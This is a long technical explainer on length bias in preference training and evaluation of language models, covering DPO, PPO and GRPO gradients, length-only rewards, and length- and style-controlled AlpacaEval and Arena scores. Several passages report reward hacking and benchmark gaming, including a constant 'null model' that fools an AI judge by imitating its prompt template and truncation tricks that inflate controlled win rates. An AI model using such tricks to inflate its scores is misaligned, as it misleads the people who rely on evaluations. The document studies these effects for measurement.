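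DPO lengthens answers too, although it has no separate reward model. In *Eliminating Biased Length Reliance of Direct Preference Optimization via Down-Sampled KL Divergence*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2024) trained a 13-billion-parameter Tulu 2 model on UltraFeedback, where winning answers are only about 13% longer than losing ones. The model's average answer on AlpacaEval 2 grew 42%, from 262 tokens to 372. In the same study, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which had already been through preference training, stayed at about 420 tokens. But earlier preference training does not reliably prevent longer answers. In *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization*, Liu, Bai and colleagues (2024) also trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback, and its answers grew from 326 tokens to 393.

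Lu and colleagues argue that part of the lengthening comes from DPO's formula. The probability of an answer is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so the logarithm in the implicit reward is a sum over tokens:

$$\beta \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} = \beta \sum_{t=1}^{|y|} \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

Here $|y|$ is the number of tokens in the answer, and $y_{<t}$ are the tokens before token $t$. Suppose $\beta$ is 0.1 and training has raised the log probability of every token in two answers by 0.02. If one answer has 100 tokens and the other has 300, their implicit rewards are 0.2 and 0.6. The Bradley-Terry formula then gives the longer answer a 60% chance of being preferred, only because it has more tokens.

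Lu and colleagues describe the reward as overestimated when the chosen answer is longer and underestimated when it is shorter. They add that overestimated rewards contribute more to the training update, but this doesn't follow from the formula. DPO gives a pair less weight as the chosen answer's lead grows. The dependence on length is easier to see in the update itself, which moves the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

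$$\beta\,\sigma(-\Delta)\left[\sum_{t=1}^{|y_w|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{w,t}) - \sum_{t=1}^{|y_l|} \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_{l,t})\right]$$

where $y_w$ is the chosen answer, $y_l$ the rejected one, and $\Delta$ the chosen answer's lead in implicit reward. (The formula omits the prompt and the preceding tokens for brevity.) A chosen answer of 300 tokens contributes 300 terms, and a rejected answer of 100 tokens contributes 100. Every token before the last is also a decision to keep writing, so this pair pushes the policy towards continuing at 299 points and away from it at 99. When the shorter answer wins, the pushes are reversed. They would roughly cancel if long and short answers won equally often. Longer answers win more often in most preference data, so on balance DPO pushes the policy to continue.

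Liu, Bai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by a different route. They differentiate the DPO loss $\mathcal{L}$ with respect to the probabilities of the two answers and find that

$$\left|\frac{\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\partial \mathcal{L} / \partial \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}\right| = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}$$

Each extra token multiplies an answer's probability by a number below one, so longer answers are usually less probable. The DPO loss is more sensitive to the probability of the less probable answer, so training mainly changes the probability of the longer one. It makes a longer chosen answer more likely, but when the rejected answer is longer, it mainly makes that answer less likely, which does not necessarily make the short chosen answer more likely. Liu, Bai and colleagues see this asymmetry as the main cause of verbosity.

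With an average token probability of 0.5, 50 extra tokens make an answer about $10^{15}$ times less probable, but this ratio overstates the effect on training. Training changes the probabilities of whole answers only through the parameters, and a change in the parameters moves an answer's probability in proportion to that probability. The ratio therefore cancels, and the log probabilities of both answers receive the same weight, $\beta\sigma(-\Delta)$, as in the update above. The update still depends on the number of tokens.

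Lu and colleagues tested the role of the formula by training on two subsets of 27,000 UltraFeedback pairs. In one, the chosen answer was always longer, and in the other it was always shorter. Before this training, the Tulu model averaged 49.7 points on five benchmarks of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. DPO raised the average to 51.0 with the long-chosen subset but lowered it to 40.6 with the short-chosen one. The team then used SamPO, their variant of DPO, which compares equal numbers of randomly sampled tokens from the two answers. With SamPO, the model averaged 49.7 after training on the short-chosen subset. Only the loss had changed, so it was responsible for the nine-point difference.

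That test measured accuracy, but the lengths of the trained models' answers suggest that the token sum explains only part of the lengthening. On the full dataset, DPO added 110 tokens to the Tulu model's answers, and SamPO removed 33 of them. In six other comparisons by Liu, Bai and colleagues, SamPO removed between 9% and 59% of the tokens that DPO had added on AlpacaEval 2. *BA-DPO* (2026) found longer answers under SamPO than under plain DPO on another preference dataset, MultiPref, with models of 0.5 billion and 8 billion parameters.

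The source of the preference labels also affects length. *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) compared DPO on preferences from GPT-4o with DPO on pairs labelled by the size of the model that wrote each answer. Training on GPT-4o's preferences gave answers about 200 characters longer, which the paper attributes to the AI judge's length bias. But developers still correct for the token sum. *Limite 1B*, a technical report from November 2026, replaces it with an average over tokens so that length no longer inflates the gap between two answers.

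### Beyond the lengths in the training data

In *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024) trained a 2.8-billion-parameter model on Anthropic's dialogue comparisons and on Reddit summaries. Chosen answers were only slightly longer than rejected ones, averaging 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in the dialogues and 37.9 against 35.2 in the summaries. DPO still produced answers about twice as long on average as those in the data. In one dialogue run, answers grew to almost twice the SFT model's length within the first tenth of a pass through the data. The win rate peaked at that point, while length and KL divergence kept rising.

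To find the cause, Park and colleagues computed the implicit reward on two sets of answers. On the answers in the preference data, it had little or no correlation with length. On the policy's own answers, length explained 30% to 46% of its variation. Many of these answers were out of distribution (unlike the training examples) because they were much longer. The preference pairs contain little information about how to score such answers, so the implicit reward has to extrapolate. A preference for length that is too slight to detect in the data can then become large. A separate reward model has the same weakness when it scores a policy's new answers during PPO. The problem is surprising in DPO because DPO never scores new answers during training.

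Some of this correlation would appear even without extrapolation. When an answer comes from the policy itself, the expected log ratio at each token is a KL divergence, which cannot be negative. The implicit reward adds up these log ratios, so longer answers tend to have a higher reward regardless of what the policy learned about length. Park and colleagues' experiment does not separate this effect from any real extrapolation.

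The difference between the two sets of answers still matters when checking a reward for length bias. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) shows more generally that how much a reward relies on a feature such as length depends on the answers used to measure it. A reward can look neutral on a fixed dataset and still favour longer answers among those a trained policy writes.

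### Reasoning traces and GRPO's division by length

The lengths discussed so far are of final answers, the text a user reads. Reasoning models also write a trace to work through a problem before answering. Traces often grow during reinforcement learning on mathematics, where the reward usually comes from checking the result, without raters or a learned reward model. A longer trace is therefore not evidence that raters prefer long answers, and a trace can double in length while the final answer remains a single number.

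DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which DeepSeek trained by applying reinforcement learning directly to a base model with no SFT stage, produced steadily longer responses as training went on. Many researchers took this as a sign of improving reasoning. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argue that some of the growth may come from the GRPO formula. Leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO maximises

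$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i} \frac{A_i}{|o_i|} \sum_{t} \rho_{i,t}$$

where $G$ is the number of responses in the group, $|o_i|$ the length of response $i$ in tokens, $A_i$ its advantage, and $\rho_{i,t}$ the ratio of a token's new probability to its old one. Each token's weight is proportional to $A_i / |o_i|$. If a correct response has an advantage of +1, each token receives a weight of +0.01 when the response has 100 tokens and +0.001 when it has 1,000. For an incorrect response with an advantage of −1, the weights are −0.01 and −0.001. GRPO therefore reinforces short correct responses more strongly per token and penalises long incorrect ones more weakly.

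The net effect on length depends on how often the model is right. According to *Dissecting Long-Chain-of-Thought Reasoning Models* (2025), training only on correct responses should favour shorter responses, and training only on incorrect ones should favour longer responses. *RL in Name Only?* (2025) found evidence for this with a related fine-tuning method, which produced longer outputs when trained on both correct and incorrect responses than on correct ones alone. *Length-Unbiased Sequence Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that the two effects roughly balance within each GRPO step, so the length bias is modest. It describes a stronger bias in GSPO, a successor to GRPO that weights whole responses instead of single tokens. Clipping in GSPO makes correct responses dominate the updates, so responses tend to get shorter.

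Early in training, the effect can be small. *R²PO* (2026) measured responses to 100 grade-school math problems after 100 steps of GRPO. Incorrect responses had grown from 281 to 295 tokens, while correct ones stayed at 212. Incorrect responses were already longer before training, perhaps because harder problems need more steps. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* (2026) also reports longer incorrect responses under GRPO, but such a gap alone does not show that the formula caused it.

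Changing the formula gives stronger evidence. Liu, Chen and colleagues stopped dividing by response length and stopped dividing advantages by their standard deviation, and called the result Dr. GRPO, short for "GRPO Done Right". Incorrect responses no longer grew progressively longer, and the model's reasoning performance did not decline. However, *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that the correction makes updates noisier. DAPO, another variant, divides by the total number of tokens in the group, so a response's length no longer affects the weight of its tokens.

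Liu, Chen and colleagues report other evidence that weakens the link between longer traces and better reasoning. DeepSeek-V3-Base, from which DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, wrote phrases such as "wait" and "let's check" before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero's responses included this kind of reflection more often, but those that did were not necessarily more accurate.

The division by length may also affect final answers. Liu, Chen and colleagues found it in all the popular open-source PPO implementations they examined, although PPO's formula does not include it. They suspect programmers carried it over from pretraining, where it does no harm because all sequences have the same length. When GRPO trains on a learned reward model, answers scoring above and below the group's average take the place of correct and incorrect ones. If the reward model scores longer answers higher, the above-average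 answers tend to be long, and the division weakens the push towards each of their tokens. It also strengthens the push away from each token in short, low-scoring answers. The mathematics experiments do not show which effect is larger, because their rewards depended on correctness.

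## How much of the reward gain is length alone

PPO raised the reward of all three policies that Singhal and colleagues trained, and it also made the policies' answers longer. Two of their experiments help show how much of the higher reward comes from length. In one, they compared answers of similar length before and after training. In the other, they replaced the reward model with a formula that measures only length.

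### Comparing rewards at equal length

The team sorted the answers of the SFT model and the PPO policy by length into buckets 20 tokens wide. In each bucket, they subtracted the SFT model's average reward from the policy's. They then averaged these differences, giving more weight to buckets with more answers from the two models combined. They call this weighted average the non-length reward gain.

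Suppose there are only two length buckets, short and long. Before training, short answers have an average reward of 0 and long ones 1, and 20% of answers are long, so the overall average is 0.20. After training, short answers average 0.1 and long ones 1.1, and 80% are long, so the overall average is 0.90. The total gain is 0.70, but answers of a given length improved by only 0.10, or 14% of the total. The other 0.60 comes from the model writing long answers more often.

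With the same number of answers from each model, the two parts add up exactly:

$$\Delta R = \sum_b \bar{p}_b\,\Delta r_b + \sum_b \bar{r}_b\,\Delta p_b$$

Here $p_b$ is the share of answers in bucket $b$, and $r_b$ is their average reward. $\Delta$ means the change from the SFT model to the policy, and a bar denotes the mean of the SFT and policy values. The first sum is the non-length reward gain, and the second is the gain from the change in lengths.

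| Dataset | Total reward gain | Non-length reward gain | Non-length share | Non-length share with three times the KL coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 0.82 | 0.02 | 2.0% | 15.1% |
| Stack | 0.89 | 0.48 | 53.4% | 56.5% |
| RLCD | 0.94 | 0.25 | 27.2% | 19.1% |

The share of the reward gain not explained by length was smallest on WebGPT, where reward correlated most strongly with length, and largest on Stack, where the correlation was weakest. Stack answers also had little room to get longer, which limited how much reward the policy could gain from length.

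The 2.0% figure is the least reliable. The method needs answers from both models in the same length bucket, but on WebGPT the SFT model averaged 100 tokens and the policy 230, so the comparison relies heavily on the SFT model's longest answers and the policy's shortest. The team therefore repeated it with three times the KL coefficient, which kept the policy's answers much shorter and gave a share of 15.1%. That share is 0.03 divided by a total gain of 0.20, but the average rewards listed elsewhere in the paper imply a gain of 0.39 and a share of about 8%. For the standard run, the same averages imply a gain of 0.70 instead of 0.82. On any of these figures, at least five sixths of the WebGPT gain came from the change in length.

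The buckets also mix answers to different prompts, and reward levels aren't comparable across prompts, so two bucket averages can differ because the prompts differ. A policy can raise the non-length share by adding bold text without adding words, so that share doesn't measure substance.

### A reward that measures only length

For the second experiment, the team ran PPO with this reward:

$$R^*(y) = 1 - \left|\frac{\text{len}(y)}{L} - 1\right|$$

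The target length $L$ was 156 tokens on WebGPT, 250 on Stack and 120 on RLCD. An answer at the target length scores 1 and an answer half as long scores 0.5, regardless of content. The team also tried this reward without the KL penalty, and tried picking the longest of eight answers from the SFT model with no training. A panel of 12 simulated annotators, built on OpenAI models, compared the results with ordinary SFT answers to 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives win rates over the SFT model, with average length in tokens in brackets.

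| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length-only reward | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| The same without the KL penalty | 53% (167) | 58% (248) | 51% (163) |
| Longest of eight SFT answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

With 500 prompts, sampling error is about four points either way, so the learned reward did no better than the length-only one on any dataset. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) cites this result as the clearest earlier example of an apparent quality gain that came mostly from length, and concludes that optimising against such a reward model largely optimises for length.

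Two policies can reach the same win rate in different ways, so win rates alone don't show that they improved for the same reason. On WebGPT, the length-only policy added 18 tokens to the average answer and the standard policy added 130, yet their win rates were two points apart. The experiment does show that a policy can reach a win rate of around 60% over the SFT model with a reward that contains no information about content. Such a win rate is therefore poor evidence that a reward model has learned what people value.

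The judges may have a length bias, but they did not choose answers on length alone. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave an average of 141 tokens and won only 48% of comparisons, while the length-only policy won 56% with shorter answers. The same happened on RLCD. Picking the longest sample selects answers that are long for any reason, including repetition, and sets no target length to discourage extremes. On Stack, all four methods produced about 250 tokens and won 57% to 59%, so length could account for the whole gain there. The SFT model's answers to Stack questions were sometimes very thin, including one published example that is little more than three links.

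Singhal and colleagues suggest that the KL penalty explains why length-only training did better than picking the longest answer. Repetitive text is improbable under the SFT model, so the penalty discourages it, and the policy may have had to become more descriptive to reach the target length. Removing the penalty lowered performance on RLCD by 13 points, which fits this explanation. The drops of three points on WebGPT and one on Stack could be chance.

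The explanation is incomplete, though. If reward depends only on length, the exact solution to the KL-penalised objective multiplies the SFT model's probabilities by the same factor for all answers of the same length to a given prompt. The resulting policy would write long answers more often, but its 118-token answers would be no better than the SFT model's 118-token answers. The same is true of picking the longest of eight answers. Any improvement at a given length must therefore have come from how PPO training proceeds in practice. PPO may, for example, have made the policy's sampling less random, but the experiment did not test this.

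### What else changes when answers get longer

Longer answers may also be better, and the bucket method counts much of that improvement as an effect of length. In one WebGPT example, the question is which of four mixtures a strong magnet will separate. The SFT model chose paper cups and plastic cups. The PPO policy correctly chose iron nails and aluminium nails, then added a long paragraph about magnets, glass and salt. The correct choice was the most valuable change, but the new answer falls in a bucket of much longer responses. In another example, a one-sentence answer about why adults don't roll out of bed became a paragraph of speculation. A handful of examples can't show which kind of change was more common.

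Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, tried to isolate the effect of length on reward by comparing pairs of rewrites by GPT-4o, much as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, so that side effects such as corrected typos would cancel out. For several leading reward models, this method found a much smaller effect of length than a plain comparison of long and short answers did. Reber and colleagues conclude that length bias may be mainly an artefact of the plain comparison. They also tested the method on a sentiment classifier, for which length should not matter. Even when the longer reviews in the test data were mostly positive, the method found an effect near zero, while the plain comparison found a large, false effect.

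These reward models were stronger than the 7-billion-parameter ones from 2023, so the result doesn't overturn the WebGPT figures. It also depends on GPT-4o's ability to lengthen an answer without changing its content. If the longer versions were mostly padding, a small effect is desirable, but it doesn't show how much reward comes from length that carries information.

Length and score can correlate strongly even when a judge has no preference for length. In *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), six AI judges graded answers against a list of criteria. For every judge, the median rank correlation between length and score among answers to the same question was between 0.60 and 0.74, about as high as in the Singhal reward models. But one model's answers were 2.3 times as long as another's, and the two models' average scores were nearly equal (0.875 and 0.868). The paper attributes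 the correlation to longer answers to a given question covering more of the criteria. A difference in ability between the two models could still hide a small preference for length. The explanation fits the Singhal reward models less well, since they had no list of criteria and their most confident mistakes nearly always favoured the longer answer.

Even when longer answers contain more content, some of it may not be good. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), answers grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters during training. Longer answers met more of the criteria that require something to be present, but length had almost no relation to whether answers met the criteria that require something to be absent. Longer answers also make more claims, each of which may be wrong. The paper presents these as correlations and does not claim that the criteria caused the growth.

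### Human comparisons of summaries

The experiments described so far rely on reward models or AI judges. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) measured the effect of length on human judgments. They trained models with up to 6.7 billion parameters to summarise Reddit posts, using PPO and a reward model based on human comparisons. Labelers then compared the models' summaries with those written by the original posters.

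Labelers preferred the largest PPO model's summaries about 70% of the time. The team fitted a regression to the comparisons and used it to predict a rate of about 65% for summaries of equal length. Differences in length explained about a third of the gap between this model and an SFT model of the same size. The PPO model also did better than the SFT model at every length the team examined.

Some of that third may be real improvement. When labelers rated coverage, accuracy and coherence separately, the PPO models beat the SFT models on all three, particularly on coverage, where extra words should help. But the reward model also favored longer summaries. When people had improved a summary by making it shorter, the reward model preferred the improved version 62.6% of the time, compared with 76.4% for human evaluators.

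*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) applied a similar correction to policies trained on human labels and policies trained on AI labels. Human raters compared both kinds with the SFT model.

| Task and source of training labels | Win rate over the SFT model | Win rate at equal length | Share of the lead over 50% that remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries, human labels | 73% | 61% | 48% |
| Summaries, AI labels | 71% | 59% | 43% |
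| Helpful dialogue, human labels | 64% | 61% | 79% |
| Helpful dialogue, AI labels | 63% | 61% | 85% |

Length accounted for about half of the lead on summaries and about a fifth on dialogue. These shares are rough. In another comparison in the same paper, also between summaries from human-label training and from the SFT model, the correction lowered the win rate from 74% to 67%, which leaves 71% of the lead over 50%. According to the paper, the correction works only if the regression has learned the true relation between length and preference. For harmlessness, the correction slightly increased the gain. The share of harmless answers after training on human labels rose from 76% to 78%, compared with 64% for the SFT model.

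These results attribute much less of the gain to length than the WebGPT and RLCD reward figures do, but they measure human preference rather than reward. The reward figures include the full effect of the reward model's preference for length, which human raters may not share. A policy can therefore gain most of its reward through length while raters prefer its answers largely for other reasons. Summaries also leave less room to exploit length. Stiennon and colleagues limited theirs to 48 tokens, so the policy could not double the length of its outputs as the WebGPT policy did.

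The instructions to raters also matter. For *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021), labelers judged how well each summary used its length, treating a 100-token summary, for example, as if it had a budget of 100 tokens. Length then had no significant effect on their judgments of quality.

### Reward gains with a less biased reward model

A more recent paper, *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025), split the reward gain into the part due to length and the rest, and got almost the opposite result to WebGPT. It trained 7- and 8-billion-parameter models with DPO and three other methods, and scored their answers with ArmoRM. It then estimated how the score varied with length in each trained model's answers and subtracted that effect.

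Training a Llama model with DPO on the Magpie-Air dataset raised its average reward from 0.1519 to 0.1943, a gain of 0.042. After the correction, 0.039 of that gain remained, or 91%. In the paper's three other combinations of model and dataset, between 89% and 100% of DPO's gain remained.

The main difference is probably the reward model, ArmoRM, which its developers trained to counteract length bias. The team also selected training checkpoints partly on the length-corrected reward, which favours a high figure. The correction removes only a linear effect of length. Formatting may account for some of the remaining gain, since ArmoRM nearly always favours bold text.

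Judged quality can also rise substantially with almost no increase in length. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026), standard GRPO doubled the average response of an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens. A version of GRPO that takes length into account raised the model's score on Arena-Hard-Auto, a chat benchmark with an AI judge, from 77.2 to 92.8, with an average response of 1,178 tokens. Longer answers cannot explain that gain, but changes in formatting could.

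### Rewarding format alone

None of these studies shows how much of the gain that remains at equal length comes from layout and how much from substance. The nearest equivalent to the length-only experiment comes from mathematics, where "format" has a narrower meaning than lists and bold text. In *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained models with GRPO, using a reward of 1 if an answer followed the standard presentation of a mathematical solution and 0 otherwise. They compared this with a reward for correct answers.

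Rewarding format alone and rewarding correctness improved a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model about equally over roughly the first 15 training steps, which produced about 85% of the total improvement. The format-only model then stopped improving. Its average score on three mathematics tests had risen from 36.6 to 51.6, compared with 53.0 for the model trained on correctness, so format alone gave 91% of the gain from training on correctness. The share was 59% for a model based on Llama and 44% for one based on Mistral.

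Adding a reward for medium-length responses raised those two shares to 85% and 88%. Xin and colleagues report higher figures, from 92% to 107% across six models, because they divide one final score by the other, and those scores include what the model could do before training. For the largest model, with 72 billion parameters, comparing the gains lowers their figure from 97% to 78%. When the team combined the correctness reward with a length reward that kept rising instead of favoring medium-length responses, 52.9% of responses exceeded the length limit by step 54.

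Xin and colleagues argue that the format reward helped models use knowledge they already had. With 64 attempts per problem, the original Qwen model solved 94.0% of problems on one test, and training on format left that figure unchanged. In mathematics, an automatic grader may give no credit for a correct answer it can't read, so learning the format produces a real gain in score. Putting a chat answer in a bulleted list doesn't affect whether it is right.

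*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) looked for the same pattern inside a model during GRPO on mathematics. It tracked features, or patterns of internal activity that tend to respond to a recognisable kind of text. The features that grew stronger as reward rose responded mostly to paragraph breaks, new lines, Markdown and the boundaries between reasoning steps. Accuracy rose strongly under strict grading, which depends on the required format, but only modestly under lenient grading. This gap is better evidence than the feature correlations that format drove much of the gain, because any feature that grows steadily during training will correlate with rising reward.

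## Comparing models at equal length and style

Public scores for AI assistants mostly come from benchmarks with an AI judge and from sites where people vote. In 2024, AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena (now Arena) began publishing scores that correct for length. Both use a regression that treats length as one of several influences on which model wins, then remove its contribution. The corrected score estimates how a model would do if its answers were as long as its rival's and, on Arena, as heavily formatted. Singhal and colleagues had earlier used a different method, comparing rewards within buckets of similar length.

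### How AlpacaEval controls for length

AlpacaEval uses GPT-4 Turbo as both the baseline and the judge. For each instruction, the judge gives the probability that the tested model's answer is better than the baseline's, and the win rate is the average of these probabilities. The benchmark's developers first left length uncorrected because human raters in their data had similar biases. But once AlpacaEval became a public leaderboard, model developers could improve their rank by making their models wordier.

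Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, asked what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They predict the judge's verdict on instruction $x$ with a logistic regression that has three terms:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\underbrace{\theta_m - \theta_b}_{\text{model}} + \underbrace{\phi_m \tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s_m}\Big)}_{\text{length}} + \underbrace{(\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x}_{\text{instruction}}\Big)$$

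Here $m$ is the tested model, $b$ is the baseline, and $\sigma$ is the same function as in the Bradley-Terry model. The model term is the tested model's general lead over the baseline. In the instruction term, $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty of the instruction for the baseline, and the $\psi$ values let that difficulty affect some models more than others.

The length term divides the difference between the two answers' lengths, $\ell_m - \ell_b$, by that difference's standard deviation across instructions, $s_m$, and applies the tanh function to the result. The function equals 0.76 for a difference of one standard deviation and 0.96 for two, and it never exceeds 1, so additional length has less effect as the difference grows. The coefficient $\phi_m$ sets how strongly length affects the verdict.

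After fitting the regression, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero and average the predicted probabilities over all 805 instructions:

$$\text{controlled win rate} = 100 \times \frac{1}{805}\sum_x \sigma\big(\theta_m - \theta_b + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\big)$$

Suppose the model term is −0.8 and the instruction term is zero. If $\phi_m$ is 0.9 and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, length contributes 0.9 × 0.76, or about +0.685. The sum is −0.115, which gives the model a 47% chance of winning. At equal length, the length term is zero, so the sum is −0.8 and the chance falls to 31%.

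As with an ordinary win rate, the formula gives a model exactly 50% against itself, and swapping the two models turns a score of 31% into 69%. Dubois and colleagues estimate the difficulty of the instructions from all models together, then fit the other terms separately for each model, so a new entry doesn't change the scores already on the leaderboard.

Because of this separate fitting, $\phi_m$ depends on variation among a model's own answers. It is large if the model wins more often on instructions where its answer is unusually long compared with the baseline's. In principle, the correction could miss a model whose answers always exceeded the baseline's length by the same wide margin. The length feature would then be nearly constant, and the regression could not separate its effect from the model term.

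### Tests of the correction

Dubois and colleagues tested whether wordiness still raised win rates by running the same models with three prompts: the standard one, one asking for as much detail as possible, and one asking for a concise answer containing all the necessary information. The table shows some of the win rates in per cent.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: controlled | Standard: raw | Standard: controlled | Verbose: raw | Verbose: controlled |
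|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline) | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4, June 2023 version | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

Changing one line of the prompt moved the baseline's raw win rate across a range of 41 points, which the correction reduced to under 10. Claude 2.1 could overtake the June 2023 version of GPT-4 on raw win rate just by writing more (24.4% against 15.8%), but after the correction the verbose Claude was only level with the standard GPT-4.

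The correction reduced the gain from asking for detail more for GPT-4 Turbo than for Claude 2.1. GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate rose by 14.3 points and its controlled rate by 1.6, while Claude 2.1's rose by 8.7 and 5.0. Claude's remaining five points could be length bias that the regression missed, or real improvement, since a request for detail may bring out useful facts. Dubois and colleagues count any sensitivity to these prompts against the metric, which is reasonable for a benchmark meant to compare models rather than prompts. But if the prompts had no effect on the scores, the scores would also not reflect any difference in content that the prompts produced.

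Their other main test was agreement with human votes. Across 38 models, the rank correlation between AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena rose from 0.94 to 0.98 with length control, an improvement just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.07). Arena's ranking did not yet correct for length, so the controlled score agreed better with votes that could themselves have been biased by length. The most likely explanation is that GPT-4 favored length more than Arena's users did, which fits the larger length gap Zhang and colleagues found in GPT-4's choices.

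Length control lowered the scores of several preference-trained open models. A Mistral model from the company Snorkel, trained with DPO and then run with best-of-16, gave answers that were on average 28% longer than the baseline's, and its score fell from 34.9% to 30.0%. Claude 3 Opus, whose answers were about a third shorter than the baseline's, rose from 29.0% to 40.4%, overtaking the Snorkel model. Dubois and colleagues consider this pattern consistent with open models having exploited the benchmark's length bias.

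Snorkel's 4.9-point drop does not show how much of its preference-training gain came from length, because measuring that would also require the model's raw and controlled scores from before training. The 11-point rise for Claude 3 Opus should also be interpreted with some care, because it depends on a regression's prediction for longer answers that Claude did not write. If Claude had nothing useful to add, those answers might have scored lower than predicted.

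A regression that compensates for short answers can also be gamed in a new way. Dubois and colleagues cut almost all of GPT-4's answers to a few characters, except those that were much better than the baseline's and about as long. The raw win rate was 3.7%. Because the short answers always lost and the answers of equal length won, a plain regression attributed the losses to length and predicted a win rate of 25.9% at equal length.

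To counter this, the published version of the metric includes a small penalty on large values of $\phi_m$, which makes the regression attribute poor results to the model before length. The penalty lowered the cheating model's score to 12.2%, still more than three times its raw score. Dubois and colleagues report that it hardly affected ordinary models.

They also tried simpler corrections. One averaged the win rate on instructions where the model wrote more than the baseline with the win rate where it wrote less. This reduced the effect of the verbosity prompts but was very easy to cheat, since truncation added 40.8 points. Another divided the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. Truncation added only 3.6 points to this score, compared with 8.5 for the regression, but the score agreed slightly less well with Arena (0.96) than the regression did and was more sensitive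 to the verbosity prompts.

None of these corrections deals with an AI judge's other weaknesses. In *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024) built a "null model" that gave the same answer to every instruction and reached a length-controlled win rate of 86.5%. Its answer imitated the template in which the judge receives the two answers, which confused the judge about what it was comparing. Length control could not help because the advantage did not come from length. AI judges also favour their own writing, though this problem is less extreme. In September 2026, Arena reported that AI judges preferred their own responses 70% more often than people did.

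### Style control on Arena

Arena uses a Bradley-Terry model to turn its users' votes into a score for each assistant. LMSYS's *Does style matter?*, published in 2024 by the research group that started the site, added four features to that model: answer length and the numbers of headers, lists and pieces of bold text. The probability that assistant A beats assistant B becomes

$$P(A \succ B) = \sigma\Big(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\Big), \qquad z_k = \text{normalise}\left(\frac{f_{k,A} - f_{k,B}}{f_{k,A} + f_{k,B}}\right)$$

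where $\beta$ is an assistant's strength, $f_k$ is the value of feature $k$ in an answer, and $\gamma_k$ is the feature's coefficient. The leaderboard then ranks assistants by $\beta$ alone.

Dividing by the sum makes the differences proportional. A gap of 20 tokens becomes 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens, but only 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520. Unlike AlpacaEval, Arena uses one length coefficient for all assistants.

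LMSYS fitted the regression with all four features, with formatting alone and with length alone.

| Features in the regression | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length and formatting | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

If one unit of a normalised feature is one standard deviation, as is usual, a one-unit lead in length gives an assistant a 56% chance of beating an equally strong rival, or 28% higher odds than at equal length. Zilinskas and colleagues found only 8% higher odds in the French Compar:IA votes, but they also controlled for more features of the text. A one-unit lead in all three kinds of formatting raises the chance from 50% to only about 52%.

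Without length in the regression, the same lead in formatting appears to raise the chance to 55%, and the coefficient for lists is more than three times as large. Longer answers tend to contain more lists, so the list coefficient then includes part of the effect of length. Leaving out formatting instead raises the length coefficient by only 7%. LMSYS concluded that length was the dominant factor and formatting was secondary.

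That conclusion holds for Arena's votes as a whole, but Bharadwaj and colleagues found that people clearly preferred lists when both versions of an answer were meant to have the same content. Their questions were one sentence long, while Arena's prompts include code, stories and long conversations, where a list may help much less or get in the way.

How much an assistant's rank changes depends on the coefficients and on how far its style differs from its rivals'. The table gives some overall ranks from 2024. Assistants whose scores are too close to separate can share a rank.

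| Assistant | No control | Length only | Formatting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o (latest version) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 6 | 6 | 4 | 6 |
| GPT-4o mini | 6 | 8 | 11 | 11 |
| Grok-2 mini | 6 | 15 | 15 | 18 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 16 | 14 | 8 | 10 |

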